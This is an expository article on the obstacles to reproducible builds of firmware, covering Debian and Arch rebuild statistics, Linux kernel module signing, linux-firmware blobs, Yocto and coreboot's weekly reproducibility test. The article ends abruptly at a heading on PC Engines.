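# Obstacles to reproducible builds of chip and device firmware

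## What a reproducible firmware build shows and what can prevent one

Firmware is software stored in a chip or device's memory that either starts the device or runs its internal processors. A laptop has firmware that sets up the memory and disks before the operating system loads, and its network card, battery controller and graphics chip have their own firmware. Manufacturers usually ship firmware as a binary, the machine code that a processor executes. The device's owner cannot easily tell what source code that binary came from.

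A reproducible build lets outsiders check whether a firmware binary matches its source code. A build is reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate the specified output files bit for bit. This definition closely follows the wording of *Definitions*, a page from Reproducible Builds, the non-profit project that popularised the method. The build environment includes the toolchain, which is the compiler, assembler, linker and packaging tools that turn source into a binary. It also includes build parameters, the values fed to a build besides the source, such as a date or a version string.

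In firmware, an image is the complete file written to a device's memory, and it often consists of several parts that different teams or companies built separately. A blob is a binary component that comes without source code.

### Comparing two builds

Suppose a manufacturer publishes source code and a binary. An outsider compiles the source with the same toolchain and settings, and both parties hash their binaries with a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which reduces a file of any length to 32 bytes. Finding two different files with the same SHA-256 hash is meant to be infeasible, so if the hashes match, both parties can treat the files as identical for all practical purposes without trusting each other's computers.

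Lamb and Zacchiroli (2021), in *Reproducible Builds*, describe a loose community of builders who each announce the hash they obtained. If the hashes differ, the user might trust the one that more than half of the builders report, so an attacker would have to take over at least half of them. This depends on somebody doing the rebuilding. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) points out that reproducibility alone brings end users no benefit, and that very few independent verifiers exist even for software that is reproducible. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) glossary entry *Reproducible Build* uses a separate term, "verified reproducible build", for a build that someone independent has reproduced.

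Matching hashes are strong evidence that firmware was built from the published source, but a mismatch is weak evidence of tampering, because hashes can differ when someone inserts a backdoor or when one computer's clock is a minute ahead. Some developers settle for what *Causes and Canonicalization of Unreproducible Builds in Java* (2025) calls accountable builds, in which they leave the differences in place but explain and document each one. Readers then have to judge the explanations, which takes much more work than comparing two 32-byte hashes.

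### From reviewed source to a running device

To know what a device is doing, a person must know that the source code is acceptable, that this source yields the published binary, and that the device runs that binary. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, set out this chain for trusted execution environments, protected regions of a processor that cloud customers use to run code on machines they do not control. The chain also applies to firmware.

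A reproducible build shows only that a binary matches its source. If the source contains a backdoor, every rebuild will contain it too, and the hashes will still match. A manufacturer could also publish one binary for others to reproduce and install a different one in its products. Reproducible builds are still useful because they can reveal code added during compilation. In the SolarWinds attack, which became public in December 2020, the attackers added malicious code to a network management product while it was being compiled, so no review of the original source would have caught it.

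One option for the last link is attestation. As the hardware loads code, it computes a hash of it, called the measurement, and signs the measurement with a key specific to that chip. An outside verifier checks the signature, often through a service that the chip's maker runs, and compares the measurement with a reference value, the hash that the right code should produce. If the reference value comes only from the manufacturer, attestation shows that the device runs what the manufacturer released, but not which source it was built from. If the verifier can compute the reference value from a rebuild, attestation also links the running code to its source.

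The scheme that Wilde and colleagues describe is harder to apply to firmware, because the verifier has to trust the processor and the firmware that produces the signed report. Checking that firmware requires a measurement from something beneath it, and the lowest layer is a root of trust, the chip or circuit whose code runs first.

The other option is physical readout, in which an inspector connects to the memory chip, copies its contents and compares them with the rebuilt image. This avoids relying on the device to report its own firmware correctly. But it requires access to every device inspected, shows the memory's contents only at the moment of reading, and does not work on memory that has no outside connection.

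Builds often can't be reproduced, even for products that depend on reproducibility. Wilde and colleagues examined 115 projects built for trusted execution environments, whose main selling point is attestation, and could reproduce the measurement for only ten. Most of these projects are applications, not firmware, but the causes of failure also apply to firmware, and several of the examples below come from their study.

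### A date that changes the hash

The smallest case needs two lines of C:

```c
#include <stdio.h>
int main(void) { puts("Built at " __DATE__ " " __TIME__); }
```

The compiler replaces `__DATE__` and `__TIME__` with the current date and time as text. If a program that uses `__TIME__` is compiled at 14:02:10 and again one minute later, in the same directory with the same compiler, the first binary contains "14:02:10" and the second "14:03:10". The binaries differ by one character, but their SHA-256 hashes will have nothing visibly in common, because changing a single input bit alters about half the output bits. Someone who has only the hashes cannot tell this harmless difference from a malicious one.

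The Reproducible Builds project's remedy is an environment variable, SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, which holds a date as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. If a developer sets it, the compiler uses that date instead of the current time, as GCC's *Environment Variables* documents for the GNU compiler. When the variable is set to 1672531200, both builds of the little program contain midnight on 1 January 2023, and their hashes are equal. U-Boot's *Reproducible builds* uses the same number in its example. U-Boot, a widely used program for starting embedded devices, then displays that date at start-up, no matter when it was compiled.

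Support came gradually. Reproducible Builds' *SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH* lists it in GCC from version 7 and in Clang, the other main open-source C compiler, from version 16. According to the same page, setting the computer's clock back to the same time before each build is not enough, because a long build takes a varying amount of time and a tool that runs near the end will see a different time on each run. As with any other build parameter, the publisher has to state the chosen date or take it from something the rebuilder also has, such as the time of the last change to the source.

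### Other things that make builds differ

Compilers also record the paths of source files. Memfault's *Reproducible Firmware Builds*, a tutorial from a company that makes tools for device developers, compiles one small firmware project in two directories, `/private/tmp/repos` and `/private/tmp/dev`. One binary runs, but the other crashes at boot. The program contained five file paths, and because one directory name is two letters longer than the other, the data after those paths moved. In the crashing build, this put a 64-bit counter at an address where the processor could not store it. The underlying bug was in the code for both builds, but it caused a crash in only one of them. Using relative paths in the build script and a compiler option that replaces the start of each path with a fixed string made the two builds identical.

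File order can also make builds differ. Operating systems don't guarantee the order in which they list a directory's contents. Lamb and Zacchiroli cite PikePDF, a library for handling PDF files, whose build script used such a listing to collect its source files and so linked them in an arbitrary order. Sorting the list fixes the problem. It can go unnoticed for a long time because one computer may return the same order every day. Wilde and colleagues found that the hash of one project, Mystikos, changed when they moved the build from one type of Linux file system to another.

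A patient engineer who has the source and the tools can fix all of these faults. The next few obstacles arise because an outsider lacks something that the manufacturer has.

A rebuilder may lack the right toolchain. Reproducing a build requires the same compiler, and generally the same version. Wilde and colleagues got the wrong measurement when they built Gramine, a tool for running Linux programs in Intel's protected regions, on the Ubuntu release named in its documentation. They got the right one only after Gramine's developers supplied their actual setup: a Debian system, exact dependencies, compiler flags and environment variables. If the compiler is a closed commercial product, such a list doesn't help someone without a licence.

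A blob poses a different problem because the build can still match. If an image consists of open code and one blob, the rebuilder can compile the code, copy in the manufacturer's blob, and obtain the published hash. For the blob, this match shows only that both parties used the same file. Readers of the claim "this image is reproducible" therefore need to know how much of the image the rebuilder compiled.

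An outsider cannot recreate a file that contains a signature, because only the holder of the private key can produce a valid one. Linux distributions have this problem with signed kernel modules. Secret Network, a blockchain platform, signs its production code for Intel SGX, the oldest environment in the study, with an undisclosed key, and its developers confirmed to Wilde and colleagues that outsiders cannot reproduce it. Newly generated keys and certificates also prevent exact rebuilding. Each build of a version of the web server Nginx for SGX generates a new security certificate and places it inside the measured code, so even its own developers could not get the same measurement twice.

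Signatures are easier to handle when they are in a known place. On the ESP32, a popular microcontroller from Espressif, the signature follows the code and takes up 68 bytes in one scheme and a 4-kilobyte block in the others, according to Espressif's *App Image Format*. A verifier can remove it and compare the rest. A detached signature, kept in a separate file, doesn't need to be removed. Reproducible Builds' *Making plans* accepts such trimming if the publisher documents it and supplies a script that reviewers can easily understand. Otherwise, someone could use the trimming to hide a real difference.

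Finally, some build steps depend on the machine that runs them. Reproducible Builds' *What's in a build environment?* mentions builds that turn on optimisations for the processor they run on. Two people compiling the same source with the same compiler, one on an old server and one on a new one, would then get binaries with different instructions.

### Which file has to match

A build usually produces several files, and not all of them go into the device. Espressif's development kit, ESP-IDF, produces an `.elf` file, which contains the program and debugging information, and a `.bin` file, which the developer writes to the chip. The kit has a setting for reproducible builds, which is off by default. A user of version 5.2.1 reported on GitHub that with this setting on, the `.bin` contained no full paths, but the `.elf` still contained the path to the folder where the toolchain was installed,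 which on a Mac includes the user's name.

A stray path in the `.elf` may at first seem untidy but unimportant. The definition of a reproducible build covers only the files that the publisher specifies, and participants in an early Reproducible Builds discussion of the definition wanted the output files named because builds also generate debugging files. By this reasoning, the file that should count is the one that the device stores and the hardware measures, because the last link of the chain refers to that file.

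But the `.bin` contains a hash of the `.elf`. Espressif's image format reserves a field for it near the start of the program so that developers can later find the debugging file for a given device. Two people with different user names therefore get different `.elf` files, different hashes and different `.bin` files, although, as the report notes, the chip executes the same instructions. If the image ends with the optional hash of its own contents, that hash changes too.

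A verifier could agree to ignore those fields, but this would complicate the comparison. Removing the cause is cleaner, and Espressif did so. In an earlier version of *Reproducible Builds*, Espressif promises identical `.elf` and `.bin` files regardless of the build time and the location of the project and the kit. A later version adds the location of the toolchain, which the build now replaces with the fixed text `/TOOLCHAIN`. The compiler and build tools must still be the same versions.

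### Why firmware is harder than ordinary software

Reproducible Builds' *Collaborative Working Sessions* (2022) is a page of notes from a discussion of firmware at that year's Reproducible Builds summit. The notes are terse and record opinion more than research, but the developers who took part worked on these problems. Firmware is usually cross-compiled, meaning that one kind of computer compiles code for another kind of processor, so the rebuilder needs a toolchain made for the target chip. That toolchain may be standard GCC, a patched GCC, Clang, or a closed product. The devices tend to be closed systems that give the user little control.

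According to the notes, many laptops do not accept changed firmware. The participants name Intel Boot Guard, which has the processor check the firmware's signature before running it. In theory, one could rebuild such firmware and verify it, but closed components with unknown contents make that hard. Someone who distrusts a ready-made copy of an ordinary open-source program can compile and run their own, but the owner of a locked laptop cannot install a home-made build and can only use it to compare hashes.

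The participants called this "more of a political challenge than technical", because rebuilders lack access to source and toolchains, and companies decide who gets that access. They said so few manufacturers make reproducible builds because they don't know the method, see no benefit in it, or are deterred by the cost. They also thought that demand exists, especially among companies that buy network equipment and need to trust it.

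Where the source is open, firmware may well be easier to build reproducibly than a whole operating system. Cascadian (2023), a Reproducible Builds developer, argues in the talk *Reproducible Builds All The Way Down* that firmware projects are small enough to make complete reproducibility realistic, and cites work on U-Boot and two other open projects. In the study by Wilde and colleagues, 88 of the 115 projects failed before compilation because they did not publish both source code and something to compare a build with. The work also seems manageable: one developer they interviewed said that a single employee had needed five or six weeks to make an existing project's build reproducible and write a script for outside users.

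Technical obstacles remain even after a company decides to publish, though. Of the 27 projects that offered both source and a reference, 17 could not be reproduced, and for 11 of those nobody has established why. For one of them, the payment network MobileCoin, Wilde and colleagues ruled out the clock, the build path, the file system and randomness in the compiler, but their build still did not match the release.

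## Linux distributions and the firmware they ship

A Linux distribution combines the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, with thousands of programs that other people wrote. Its developers compile each program and publish it as a package, an archive that users download and install. The Reproducible Builds project began as an attempt to make every package in the Debian distribution reproducible, and distributions still have the most experience with reproducible builds. They also supply most of the firmware that a Linux computer loads into its Wi-Fi card or graphics chip at start-up. Debian's reproducibility rates are now well above 90%, but reproducibility means much less for most firmware packages than for a text editor.

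### Two ways to test a package

In a double build, a test server compiles the same source twice under different conditions and compares the results. The second build may run with a different date, time zone, language, user name and host name. If the results differ, the package depends on something it shouldn't, and a developer can look for the cause. Neither result is the file that users download, so a double build can't reveal tampering with the published package.

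In a rebuild, the test server tries to recreate the published package. When Debian's own servers compile a package, they write a `.buildinfo` file that lists the exact versions of the tools and libraries they used. A program called rebuilderd passes this file to other tools, which fetch the same versions from an archive of old packages and set up a matching system. They then compile the source and compare the result with the file on Debian's download server. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) describes the Debian service that does this, which has run since 2024. The service copies the original conditions as closely as it can, while the double builds are used to find new sources of variation.

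The table gives results for both tests. Forky is Debian's next release, trixie is its current stable release, and amd64 is the version for ordinary PCs and servers. The double-build rate for forky comes from Reproducible Builds' running statistics, and the rebuild rates come from Levsen's talk of 9 May 2026. The Arch Linux rate is older. Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga took it from the project's test site in November 2023 for *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025).

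| Packages | Test | Reproducible |
|---|---|---|
| Debian forky, amd64 | double build | 95.2% |
| Debian forky, amd64 | rebuild | 97.2% |
| Debian forky, packages for any processor | rebuild | 98.3% |
| Debian trixie, amd64 | rebuild | 95.6% |
| Debian trixie, packages for any processor | rebuild | 91.7% |
| Arch Linux | double build, 2023 | 75.8% |

For forky, 35,675 of 37,469 source packages passed the double build. Another 1,279 produced different output in the two builds, and most of the rest failed to compile. Rebuilds should do better, since they hold constant what double builds deliberately change. The two tests also group packages differently, so the gap of two percentage points between them doesn't mean much.

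Debian's stable release, which the project recommends for everyday use, does worse than the one in preparation. The service could not recreate the processor-independent output of 2,001 source packages in the stable release. The rate for trixie's security updates on amd64 was 82.7%, although just 15 source packages account for the failures. Arch's figure is too old to compare with any of these. In November 2023, Debian's then stable release scored 95.2% in the same kind of test.

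### Reproducibility as a condition of release

Drexel and colleagues noted that none of the large distributions required packages to be reproducible at the time of their study. Debian introduced such a rule in May 2026, when its *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that the distribution "must ship reproducible packages" and that its software had begun to enforce this. Packages reach a Debian release through a staging area called testing. The software now keeps a new package out of testing if the rebuild service can't recreate it, and holds back a new version of an existing package if it has stopped being reproducible.

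The rule is less strict than the announcement suggests. Packages that have never been reproducible can stay in testing, because the release team doesn't yet consider the fault serious enough to remove them. Levsen adds that maintainers can ask for exceptions, that the team currently exempts the small packages that make up Debian's installer, and that it can ignore results from some types of processor. For duke, the release after forky, Levsen suggested a target of no unreproducible packages in "main", the part of Debian that contains only free software. Most firmware is in a separate part called non-free-firmware, which the rebuild service also tests but the suggested target doesn't cover.

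In his slides, Levsen calls full reproducibility "a political decision and nothing technical". Drexel and colleagues nearly agree. Some programs no longer have a maintainer to accept a fix, and a few developers have refused one, so a large distribution can only reach 100% reproducibility by dropping software that people use.

### An independent rebuilder for Arch Linux

A rebuild by the distribution's own developers is worth less than one by an outsider. Levsen counted five or six rebuilding services for Debian and about five for Arch, and asked the audience to set up more. Drexel and colleagues, who worked mostly at the Lucerne University of Applied Sciences and Arts, built one for Arch. They chose Arch because it changes the original programs very little and its build scripts are easy to read.

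The researchers' server checks for new packages every five minutes and sends them to worker machines, which mark each package as good, bad or not yet checked. The server does not retest a reproducible package until the next version appears. A package that fails goes back into the queue after a delay that grows with each attempt. The researchers raised the base delay from a day to a week because retries of packages unlikely to pass were delaying tests of new ones. The verifier runs on a refurbished PC with 16 gigabytes of memory, although the largest packages need workers with at least 32. A university department or a small company could therefore afford the hardware.

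The study reports no overall rate of its own. Its main results are two faults that the verifier helped to uncover. One affected 16 packages for Certbot, a program that obtains security certificates for websites and handles their private keys. Arch's build script used Certbot's version number to choose the version of a companion library, installed that library, and only then updated the version number. The published package correctly recorded the older library, but the updated script requested the newer one when run again. Two fresh builds would probably have matched, since both would have started from the updated script. The mismatch appeared only when someone tried to recreate the file that Arch had published. Debian's tests rated its own Certbot packages as reproducible, so the fault was not in Certbot itself.

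The other fault was in fwupd, the standard program for updating device firmware on Linux. One of its build scripts compressed a file with a Python library that wrote the current time into the gzip header. fwupd's developers soon accepted a patch from Drexel and colleagues that removed the timestamp. Because the fix went into the original project, every distribution that packages fwupd can benefit. But fwupd only delivers firmware that manufacturers have already compiled, so an exact rebuild of the updater doesn't help anyone check the firmware it installs.

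Timestamps are the most common known cause of unreproducible builds in Debian packages. Drexel and colleagues counted 422 documented issues in November 2023, of which 30% involved timestamps, 17% randomness and 16% file paths.

Neither test will detect a backdoor inserted by the compiler if every build uses the same compiler. A rebuild installs the compiler that the distribution used, so the rebuilt package will contain the backdoor too. Drexel and colleagues describe a check called diverse double-compiling. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, trusted compiler, and then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the final binary is identical to the suspect compiler, everything in the suspect compiler comes from its source. The check requires the compiler's source code, so outsiders can't use it on the closed compilers that some chip makers depend on.

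### What makes two Linux kernels differ

The firmware of many routers and cameras is a small Linux system, so the reproducibility of the kernel matters for firmware too. The kernel's guide, *Reproducible builds*, lists what makes two builds of the kernel differ. The build time appears in the version string that a running kernel displays and in the file dates of the initramfs, a small file system that the builder can embed in the kernel for use during start-up. The builder can also include the kernel's header files, which other software needs to compile drivers, and their file dates then become part of the build.

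Setting `KBUILD_BUILD_TIMESTAMP` overrides all three timestamps in the Linux kernel build. The kernel's code doesn't use the `__DATE__` and `__TIME__` macros, and the build prints a warning if someone adds them, so `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` is necessary only for outside code that uses them.

The kernel also records the names of the user and computer that compiled it. The builder can set both to fixed values, and the guide suggests taking the date and the address from the last change in the source repository, which a rebuilder also has. Absolute paths can appear in debugging information when the builder keeps the output separate from the source. Compiler options that rewrite paths fix most of these, but a few kernel settings embed paths regardless, and the guide advises turning those settings off.

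Random structure layout is a security feature that shuffles the order of fields in the kernel's internal data structures, so that an attacker can't predict where a particular value will be. Each build normally shuffles them differently. To make the build reproducible, the builder has to generate the random seed in advance and reuse it. A distribution that wants outsiders to rebuild its kernel must publish the seed, which also reveals the layout to attackers. This removes some protection, although a determined attacker could work out much of the layout from the published binary anyway.

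The guide also describes a problem caused by too much reproducibility. Once a builder has fixed all the varying values, one piece of debugging information can be identical across kernel versions, and the packages that contain it then conflict when a user installs two of them. Builders can avoid this by adding an arbitrary string that differs from version to version.

### Signatures as source code

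The builder can record a value for each of these causes and give it to the rebuilder, but can't safely share a private signing key. Much of the kernel consists of modules, mostly device drivers, which it loads only when it needs them. Signing the modules lets the kernel reject any that the builder didn't sign. If the builder turns on automatic signing, each build by default creates a new key pair, signs every module with the private key and puts the public key into the kernel, so the kernel and all of its modules differ from one build to the next. Publishing the private key would make exact rebuilding possible, but it would also let an attacker sign malicious modules.

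The kernel's guide offers a remedy in four steps:

1. Generate one long-lived key and add its public certificate to the kernel's source.
2. Build the kernel and its modules with that certificate, but with automatic signing turned off.
3. Create detached signatures for the modules and publish them as source files.
4. Run a second build that attaches the signatures to the modules.

An outsider can carry out the second and fourth steps without the private key. If the outsider's unsigned modules are identical to the distribution's, attaching the published signatures produces identical signed modules. This method uses part of an earlier build's output as an input to the next build. That is fairly harmless for signatures, because they contain no processor instructions and anyone can check them against the public certificate.

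Building a reproducible kernel with signed modules is a lot of work, and distributions have settled on different compromises. Weißschuh (2026) reports in *The last step to secure reproducible distribution kernels* that Debian uses a fixed key and accepts a more complicated build, NixOS turns module signatures off to keep its kernel reproducible, and Arch keeps the signatures and accepts a kernel package that nobody can reproduce. The openSUSE developer Bernhard M. Wiedemann (2025) wrote in *Looking for feedback on CONFIG_MODULE_HASHES for Linux* that openSUSE signs its modules one at a time outside the build and would be glad not to have to sign 5,289 of them. Debian proposed its own version of detached module signatures in 2016 but later gave it up, a participant recalled in a 2025 discussion on the kernel's mailing lists.

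Developers disagree about whether the signatures are worth this trouble. Bottomley (2025), in a reply on the same mailing lists, argued that a verifier can strip the signatures before comparing. Engelen (2025) replied that distributions usually put the signed modules into a disk image, so a verifier comparing two images has to unpack them, find every module and strip each one. Engelen's point also applies to firmware images, which often contain signed parts inside larger files. Bottomley's method is easier than the four steps for a single module, but for a complete image it requires writing special comparison software and persuading others to trust it.

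### Replacing signatures with hashes

*module: Introduce hash-based integrity checking* (Weißschuh, 2026), a patch series, proposes using a Merkle tree instead of signatures to check the modules that come with a kernel. No key is needed because the modules' contents are known by the time the kernel is finished, so the kernel can store a hash that covers them all. The build hashes every module, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair until one hash, the root, remains. It stores the root in the kernel. When the kernel loads a module, it hashes it, combines the result with neighbouring hashes from the tree, and checks that it arrives at the stored root. With openSUSE's 5,289 modules, checking one module would take at most 13 neighbouring hashes.

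No step uses a secret, so an outsider with the same source and tools gets the same root and modules. Weißschuh argues against stripping signatures because every exclusion from a comparison makes mistakes more likely and forces each user to adopt new tools. In a review of the patches, Biggers (2026) added that checking hashes is much simpler than checking signatures, which depends on several standards for encoding keys and certificates.

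In another reply, Howells (2026) objected that people also need to load modules that were not part of the original kernel build. This is a real limit, because a tree can only cover modules that exist when the build ends. A graphics driver compiled separately will still need a signature or some other check, and an early revision of the patches made the new scheme compatible with signatures. Howells also complained that a table of hashes would add about a third of a megabyte to the kernel. That was fair for the first versions, which stored a plain list, but Weißschuh had replaced the list with a tree in January 2026, a few weeks before Howells wrote.

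The kernel does not appear to have adopted the scheme. Weißschuh published the fifth version of the patches on 5 May 2026 and was still answering reviewers' comments two weeks later. The patches would change the kernel's guide to reproducible builds, but in July the copy in linux-next, where developers collect changes for the next kernel, still had the old section on signing. Weißschuh's talk for the Linux Plumbers Conference in October 2026 again describes hash checking as a proposal and includes open problems in the build system among the topics for discussion.

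### Firmware packages that only copy

The kernel's developers keep most of the firmware that Linux drivers need in a separate collection called linux-firmware. It holds files for hardware ranging from Intel Wi-Fi cards to Nvidia graphics chips. Manufacturers compile these files and submit the binaries. An index called WHENCE lists the driver that uses each file and the licence under which others may distribute it. Source code is available for only a small minority, such as carl9170, the firmware for an old family of Atheros USB Wi-Fi adapters. For most of the rest, the manufacturer has published only the binary, under a licence that allows others to redistribute it.

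Debian turns most of this collection into packages in non-free-firmware. The build unpacks the collection, sorts the files into packages by manufacturer or device type, and adds a description and the licences, but it doesn't compile the blobs. A rebuilder who starts from the same collection copies the same blobs into the same places and gets the same package if the dates and compression settings match. If a manufacturer's binary contained a backdoor, the rebuild service would still mark the package as good.

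The result is formally correct because the Reproducible Builds definition, which Levsen's slides repeat, lets authors or distributors decide what counts as source code. Debian's source package for this firmware includes the blob, just as the kernel's four-step remedy puts signatures among the source files. Unlike a signature, which contains no code, the blob is the code a reviewer would want to examine.

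A match for such a package shows that Debian passed on the file from linux-firmware unchanged. This makes it harder for someone inside Debian to give users an altered blob.

A system can have a high percentage of reproducible packages even if its firmware was never rebuilt from source, because packages that only copy blobs can count as reproducible. Debian has a program that calculates how much of a user's own system is reproducible. In Levsen's example, 60 of 2,268 packages are unreproducible, which makes the system 97.35% reproducible. Suppose that ten of the reproducible packages only copy blobs. Excluding them would lower the rate to 97.34%, and counting them as failures would lower it only to 96.91%. Yet those ten packages might contain all the code that runs on the computer's Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and graphics chips.

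A match would be more informative for the firmware of two other Atheros USB Wi-Fi chips, the AR9271 and AR7010, because Qualcomm Atheros released its source code. Debian compiles this code into the firmware-ath9k-htc package in main. The chips have Xtensa processors, so the build needs a version of GCC adapted to them. A rebuilder has to recreate this compiler and then the firmware. If the result matches Debian's package, the rebuilder has shown that the firmware Debian ships was compiled from C code that anyone can read. The chips also accept firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed, so owners can install their own builds.

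Under Debian's new rule for testing, a package that copies a blob will pass almost automatically, while one that compiles firmware with its own special compiler has many more ways to fail. A new package of the second kind that fails will stay out of testing until somebody fixes it, even though its source makes it far easier to check than the blob.

Outside developers could fix reproducibility problems in firmware if they had its source code. Levsen counts 4,347 reproducibility bugs that developers have fixed in Debian, most of them by sending changes to the original projects. For *It's like flossing your teeth* (2023), Fourné and colleagues interviewed 24 people from the Reproducible Builds project and found that progress depended largely on highly motivated individuals and on good communication with the developers of the original programs. The interviewees had all chosen to work on reproducible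 builds, so the study offers little evidence about developers who never took an interest. Their approach only works if outsiders can read the code, find problems such as a stray timestamp and propose changes, which only the manufacturer can do when the firmware is a binary blob.

### Yocto and the makers of devices

Many manufacturers build their devices' software with the Yocto Project instead of starting from Debian. Yocto is a set of tools and build instructions for assembling a small Linux system for a particular product. It compiles its own cross-compiler from source, so a rebuilder doesn't have to find the right one. According to the Yocto Project's manual, the same configuration should produce the same binary now or in five years, in any directory, and on whatever Linux distribution the builder uses.

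To make builds reproducible, Yocto limits what each part of the build can access. Every program compiles against a private set of files that contains only its declared libraries, and the build can call only approved tools from the host computer. Otherwise, a build might detect an extra library on one developer's machine and silently enable a feature that is missing from everyone else's build. Compiler options also replace source file paths with fixed ones.

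Yocto's automated test builds the software twice and compares the resulting packages. The first build may reuse stored results from earlier work, while the second compiles nearly everything afresh, possibly on a different distribution. As of the 2021 release covered by the manual's status report, every component in the core collection was reproducible except software written in Go and the documentation for Ruby. At that time, the output of Go's tools depended on the directory in which they ran.

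Yocto's core collection also includes instructions for packaging linux-firmware, but Yocto only copies those files, so a double build confirms only that it copies them the same way each time. A more important limit for people who want to check a finished product is that Yocto organises its build instructions in layers and promises reproducibility only for the core one. "The moment you add another layer, this warranty is voided," according to the manual, because added layers can change how the core components are configured. Device makers nearly always add layers, typically one from the chip's manufacturer with drivers and start-up code and another with their own applications. They can run Yocto's test on the complete set, and the manual strongly advises them to make their builds reproducible before they finalise a product, since the first update would be too late. But the device maker produces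 both of the builds that the test compares, and outsiders can repeat it only if they are given all of the layers.

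## coreboot: reproducible code around closed components

coreboot is an open-source replacement for the BIOS, the firmware that starts a PC. Google ships it in Chromebooks, and smaller companies install it on laptops, routers and servers. Anyone can compile its code, and in June 2015 every image that a public test built from it was reproducible. But most modern Intel and AMD computers can't start with open code alone, because the processor makers keep parts of the start-up code closed. An image for such a computer combines code that an outsider can rebuild with blobs that an outsider can only copy.

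### From power-on to the payload

When a PC is switched on, its main memory doesn't work yet, because firmware first has to configure the memory controller. coreboot therefore starts in very cramped conditions and works in stages, which the coreboot architecture guide describes:

1. The bootblock runs first. It turns part of the processor's cache into temporary working memory, because programs written in C need somewhere to keep their variables.
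2. The romstage sets up the main memory.
3. A very small stage called postcar stops using the cache as memory and loads the next stage into main memory.
4. The ramstage sets up the remaining devices, writes tables that describe the hardware to the operating system, and locks security settings, for example by write-protecting the flash chip.
5. The payload takes over.

A payload is the program that coreboot starts after setting up the hardware, usually to find and load the operating system. SeaBIOS imitates a traditional PC BIOS, iPXE starts computers over a network, and Google's Chromebooks use depthcharge. Most payloads are separate projects with their own build scripts, so they have their own reproducibility problems.

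The build compiles each stage as a separate binary, and a program called cbfstool then assembles them into the image. Early in the process, a table called the flash map divides the chip's memory into regions. The main region contains a simple archive, the coreboot filesystem (CBFS), in which every file has a header with its name, length and type. The coreboot description of the format lists types for stages, payloads, default settings and uninterpreted data such as a splash picture. It also lists types for three kinds of vendor file: processor microcode, Intel's Firmware Support Package and a container for AMD firmware.

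This structure lets a rebuilder use cbfstool to list and extract the files in two differing images and see which file is responsible. Images can also contain the configuration used to build them. In a mailing-list thread with Menzel (2015) and other developers, Emilian Bold suggested extracting that configuration, repeating the build and comparing the bytes. Bold had failed to reproduce a coreboot image from the internet in November 2014.

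### The public test

The Reproducible Builds project runs a weekly double build of coreboot's current source. On 9 November 2026, all 151 images that the test built were reproducible, according to Reproducible Builds' *Reproducible Coreboot*. The test deliberately changes these settings between the two builds:

| Setting | First build | Second build |
|---|---|---|
| Host name | one of two servers | the other server |
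| Time zone | 12 hours behind UTC | 14 hours ahead of UTC |
| Language | British English | Estonian |
| Clock | current time | 398 days, 6 hours and 23 minutes ahead |
| Kernel version reported to programs | 6.12 | 2.6 |
| Default file permissions | 0022 | 0002 |
| Program search path | standard | one extra directory |

The results page is inconsistent about whether the two builds used different dates. One row gives the same date for both and describes changing it as work in progress, while the next gives the offset of 398 days. If the offset is right, any stage that recorded its compilation time would have failed.

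Changing the language between builds caused the last failures in 2015. Menzel reported that only six boards still failed, including two from A-Trend. The second build used Swiss French at the time, and another developer traced the failures to its sorting rules, which put A_TREND before AAEON instead of after ASUS. Estonian is a good replacement for Swiss French because it sorts Z before T.

Both builds use the same toolchain, user name, user and group numbers, command shell, processor type and file system. Of these, the toolchain matters most. To reduce toolchain differences, coreboot's developers have users compile a specific cross-compiler from source, and the results page lists the version and SHA-256 hash of each source archive. The compiler was GCC 14.2.0 in the Reproducible Builds results of December 2025 and GCC 15.2.0 in November 2026, so recreating an image from December 2025 requires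 the older compiler. coreboot's instructions recommend other compilers only to people who are "feeling lucky".

The test also leaves out payloads. In the 2015 thread, Holger Levsen of Reproducible Builds wanted to add them, but no payload worked on every board. In March 2021, Reproducible Builds (2021) reported that coreboot itself was reproducible but that some of its payloads weren't. Alexander Couzens, who had fixed many of the early faults, wrote patches that pass the date, time zone and language settings to each payload's own build. The weekly test still runs without payloads, so it doesn't check how well the patches worked.

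In the same thread, Levsen also pointed out that the coreboot project didn't offer finished images for download, so there was no official file to compare with a rebuild. Users get images from Google, distributions such as Libreboot, or hardware vendors. The 100% result is about coreboot's source code and doesn't cover any of those images.

### Which boards are in the test, and why there were once 289

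The 151 images cover fewer than 151 kinds of computer. Google's boards account for 117 of them, mostly Chromebooks, and many of those have Arm processors. Another 16 run only in emulators. PC Engines, a maker of small router boards, accounts for eight, because the test builds two configurations of each of four boards. Two of the emulator images have the same hash, so there are 150 different files.

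The list leaves out popular coreboot machines. It contains no Lenovo laptops, for instance, although the Lenovo X230 is the standard example in the manual for abuild, the program that the test uses to build the images.

The total has moved up and down while the success rate stayed at 100%:

- 248 images in June 2015, according to Holger Levsen (2015), in *coreboot reproducible builds almost there*
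- 289 at some point after that, according to Phoronix's *100% Of The 289 Coreboot Images Are Now Built Reproducible*
- 128 in March 2025, according to Reproducible Builds
- 160 in December 2025
- 151 in November 2026

These totals count only images that compiled. The 2015 script ignored boards whose build failed, and the results page still gives its percentage "out of 151 built coreboot images". A board that stops compiling disappears from the total and doesn't lower the success rate.

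Missing blobs are the most likely reason for the fall from 289. coreboot's *abuild* explains that many boards need files from a separate collection of blobs. Since a patch by Georgi (2013, *build system*), the build stops if a required blob is missing. A later change by Held (*src/Kconfig*) made using blobs the default. In October 2020, Pons (2020, *util/abuild/abuild*) stopped abuild from downloading coreboot's additional collections automatically, objecting that it was fetching Qualcomm's blobs and thereby accepting their licence on the user's behalf. After that change, a test server that didn't download the collections in some other way could no longer have built any board that needs them.

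This fits the list, but the evidence is circumstantial. coreboot's developers have also dropped old boards over the years, which could explain part of the fall. A-Trend's two boards, for example, are no longer in the list.

If the explanation is right, the test mostly covers images with few blobs or none. Some may lack blobs that the real board needs. The list includes an image for a Panther Lake board, a recent Intel design that relies on Intel's closed code to set up its memory. Felix Held proposed in *util/abuild* that abuild stop requiring this code, because the requirement broke the build for new chipsets whose files Intel hadn't released yet. An image built without the code would still pass a reproducibility test, though it couldn't start a computer. The abuild manual warns that its images "may well not boot".

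### PC Engines: three faults in a shipped image

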